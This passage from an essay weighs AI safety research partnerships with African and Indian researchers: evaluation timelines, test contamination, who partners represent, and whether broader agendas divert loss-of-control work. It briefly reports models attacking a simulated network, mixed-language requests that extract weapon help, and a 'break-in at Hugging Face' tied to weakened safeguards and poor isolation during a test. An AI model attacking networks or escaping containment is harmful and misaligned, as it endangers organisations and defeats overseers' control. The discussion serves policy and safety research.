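The Volkswagen Foundation's African project will last four years, and the British fund's Hubs had five. AI models can change a lot in less time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British government tests in which models attacked a simulated company network. Over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. By the time a partnership publishes a study of one model, most users may have moved to another.

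Outside evaluators have even less time when they test a model before its release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside evaluators often can only send a model questions and read its answers, without examining its internal workings.

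Gorsky recommends that Africa respond to AI cyberattacks by sharing intelligence about threats, adopting European safety and governance frameworks, and negotiating with the companies that own the models. Gorsky's reason is that training enough African specialists would take years, while Anthropic expected models comparable to Mythos to spread within six to twelve months. Borrowing what others have built is sensible in an emergency, but it would be a poor way to choose research topics, because a framework written in Brussels reflects the concerns of people there.

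A long partnership can still be useful if it produces work that outlasts a particular model. The Malawian expression for broken waters will not change when a company releases a new version, and researchers can rerun a test that includes it in minutes. At the Delhi launch, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft called for continuous evaluation instead of one-off studies. A team that already had trained speakers, finished tests and a confidentiality agreement could do a lot in five days, while a team that had to start recruiting would get nothing done. The British fund's short deadlines favoured established partners for the same reason.

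Even good tests can become less reliable after they are published, because companies may train their models on the questions. The partnership would need to keep some of its tests private and pay people to write new ones after the original grant ends.

### Whom Southern partners speak for

Southern researchers may represent their government or an educated elite better than the people whom AI harms. Development researchers know this problem well, but in health research the ministry and the public usually both want less disease, such as malaria. With AI, a ministry that uses facial recognition or automated welfare decisions may itself cause the harm.

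The Global South Network has close ties to India's government. Singh said that his team had discussed the idea with the network's founder, Urvashi Aneja, months before the launch, and Aneja spoke warmly of working with the India AI Mission. These ties could help the network influence what the government buys, but they could also make it awkward for the network to publish a damning study of an Indian welfare system.

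Officials may also judge harms differently from users. Thigo complained in Delhi that Kenyans who turn to AI for companionship use it "for the wrong reasons", though some of those Kenyans would presumably disagree. At the same event, Sibande was concerned about dependence, not the use itself.

A government's published policy can also be an unreliable guide to its country's priorities. In April 2026 South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy after it emerged that at least six of its 67 academic references did not exist. According to SAIIA, officials used generative AI to draft the policy and did not check the results. SAIIA considers much of the content sound, but a foreign partner who treated the draft as a statement of South African priorities would have been relying partly on AI-generated text that officials had not checked.

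Northern researchers are not representative either. Nobody expects an AI researcher in San Francisco to speak for Ohio, so it would be unfair to demand that one in Nairobi speak for Kenya. The Kenyan can improve a research project just by knowing something useful that the Californian does not. But a partnership that claims to express a country's priorities should also include people who are free to criticise the government, such as patient groups or unions, and give them their own share of the budget.

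### Would a wider agenda dilute the effort?

Some people who worry about catastrophe would object to these partnerships even if they worked well, because a wider agenda could draw scarce effort away from the gravest risks. Mills's sources said that researchers have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, and some thought companies should stop training new ones. If they are right, moving even a few good researchers from controlling AI systems to studying dialects could do far more harm than good.

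That trade occurs only if the same people and money would otherwise have gone to research on loss of control. A midwife in Blantyre would not otherwise have studied the inside of a neural network, and a development agency probably would not have given its African budget to a laboratory in Berkeley. Suppose a partnership employs 20 people, two of whom would otherwise have worked on loss of control. The partnership then takes only two people from that field, and it might train newcomers who later join it.

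Some resources are fixed. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside testing takes up the time of a company's staff, who may have to supervise it. A company that allows three days for a test of Moroccan dialect might allow less time for one on biological weapons. A foundation with a fixed budget for AI safety has to cut something else to fund a new subject. The objection is reasonable in these cases, and the partnership should have to show that its work is worth more than the work it displaces.

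Partnerships might also find failures that matter for the gravest risks. For example, models are vulnerable to requests that mix languages, and someone anywhere could exploit this to get help with a weapon. A researcher who studies how people in Delhi write text messages may therefore also help to prevent mass harm.

Southern institutions can also work on control. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the break-in at Hugging Face partly on OpenAI, which had reduced the safeguards on its models and failed to isolate them properly during a test. They argue that any organisation can practise containing AI systems on its own computers without owning a frontier model. A university in Nairobi could do this with a small open model, though the results might not apply to much more capable ones.

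These examples justify research only on Southern topics that also serve Northern concerns, which leaves out the treatment of data workers and import duties on spare parts. If every project had to prove its value for preventing catastrophe, Southern researchers would again be working on other people's questions, much as Kreimer describes. A funder who thinks that catastrophe is likely, and that research can prevent it, might accept that. Other funders can support work on data workers for its own sake, whether or not anyone calls it safety research, using money that would never have gone to research on control.
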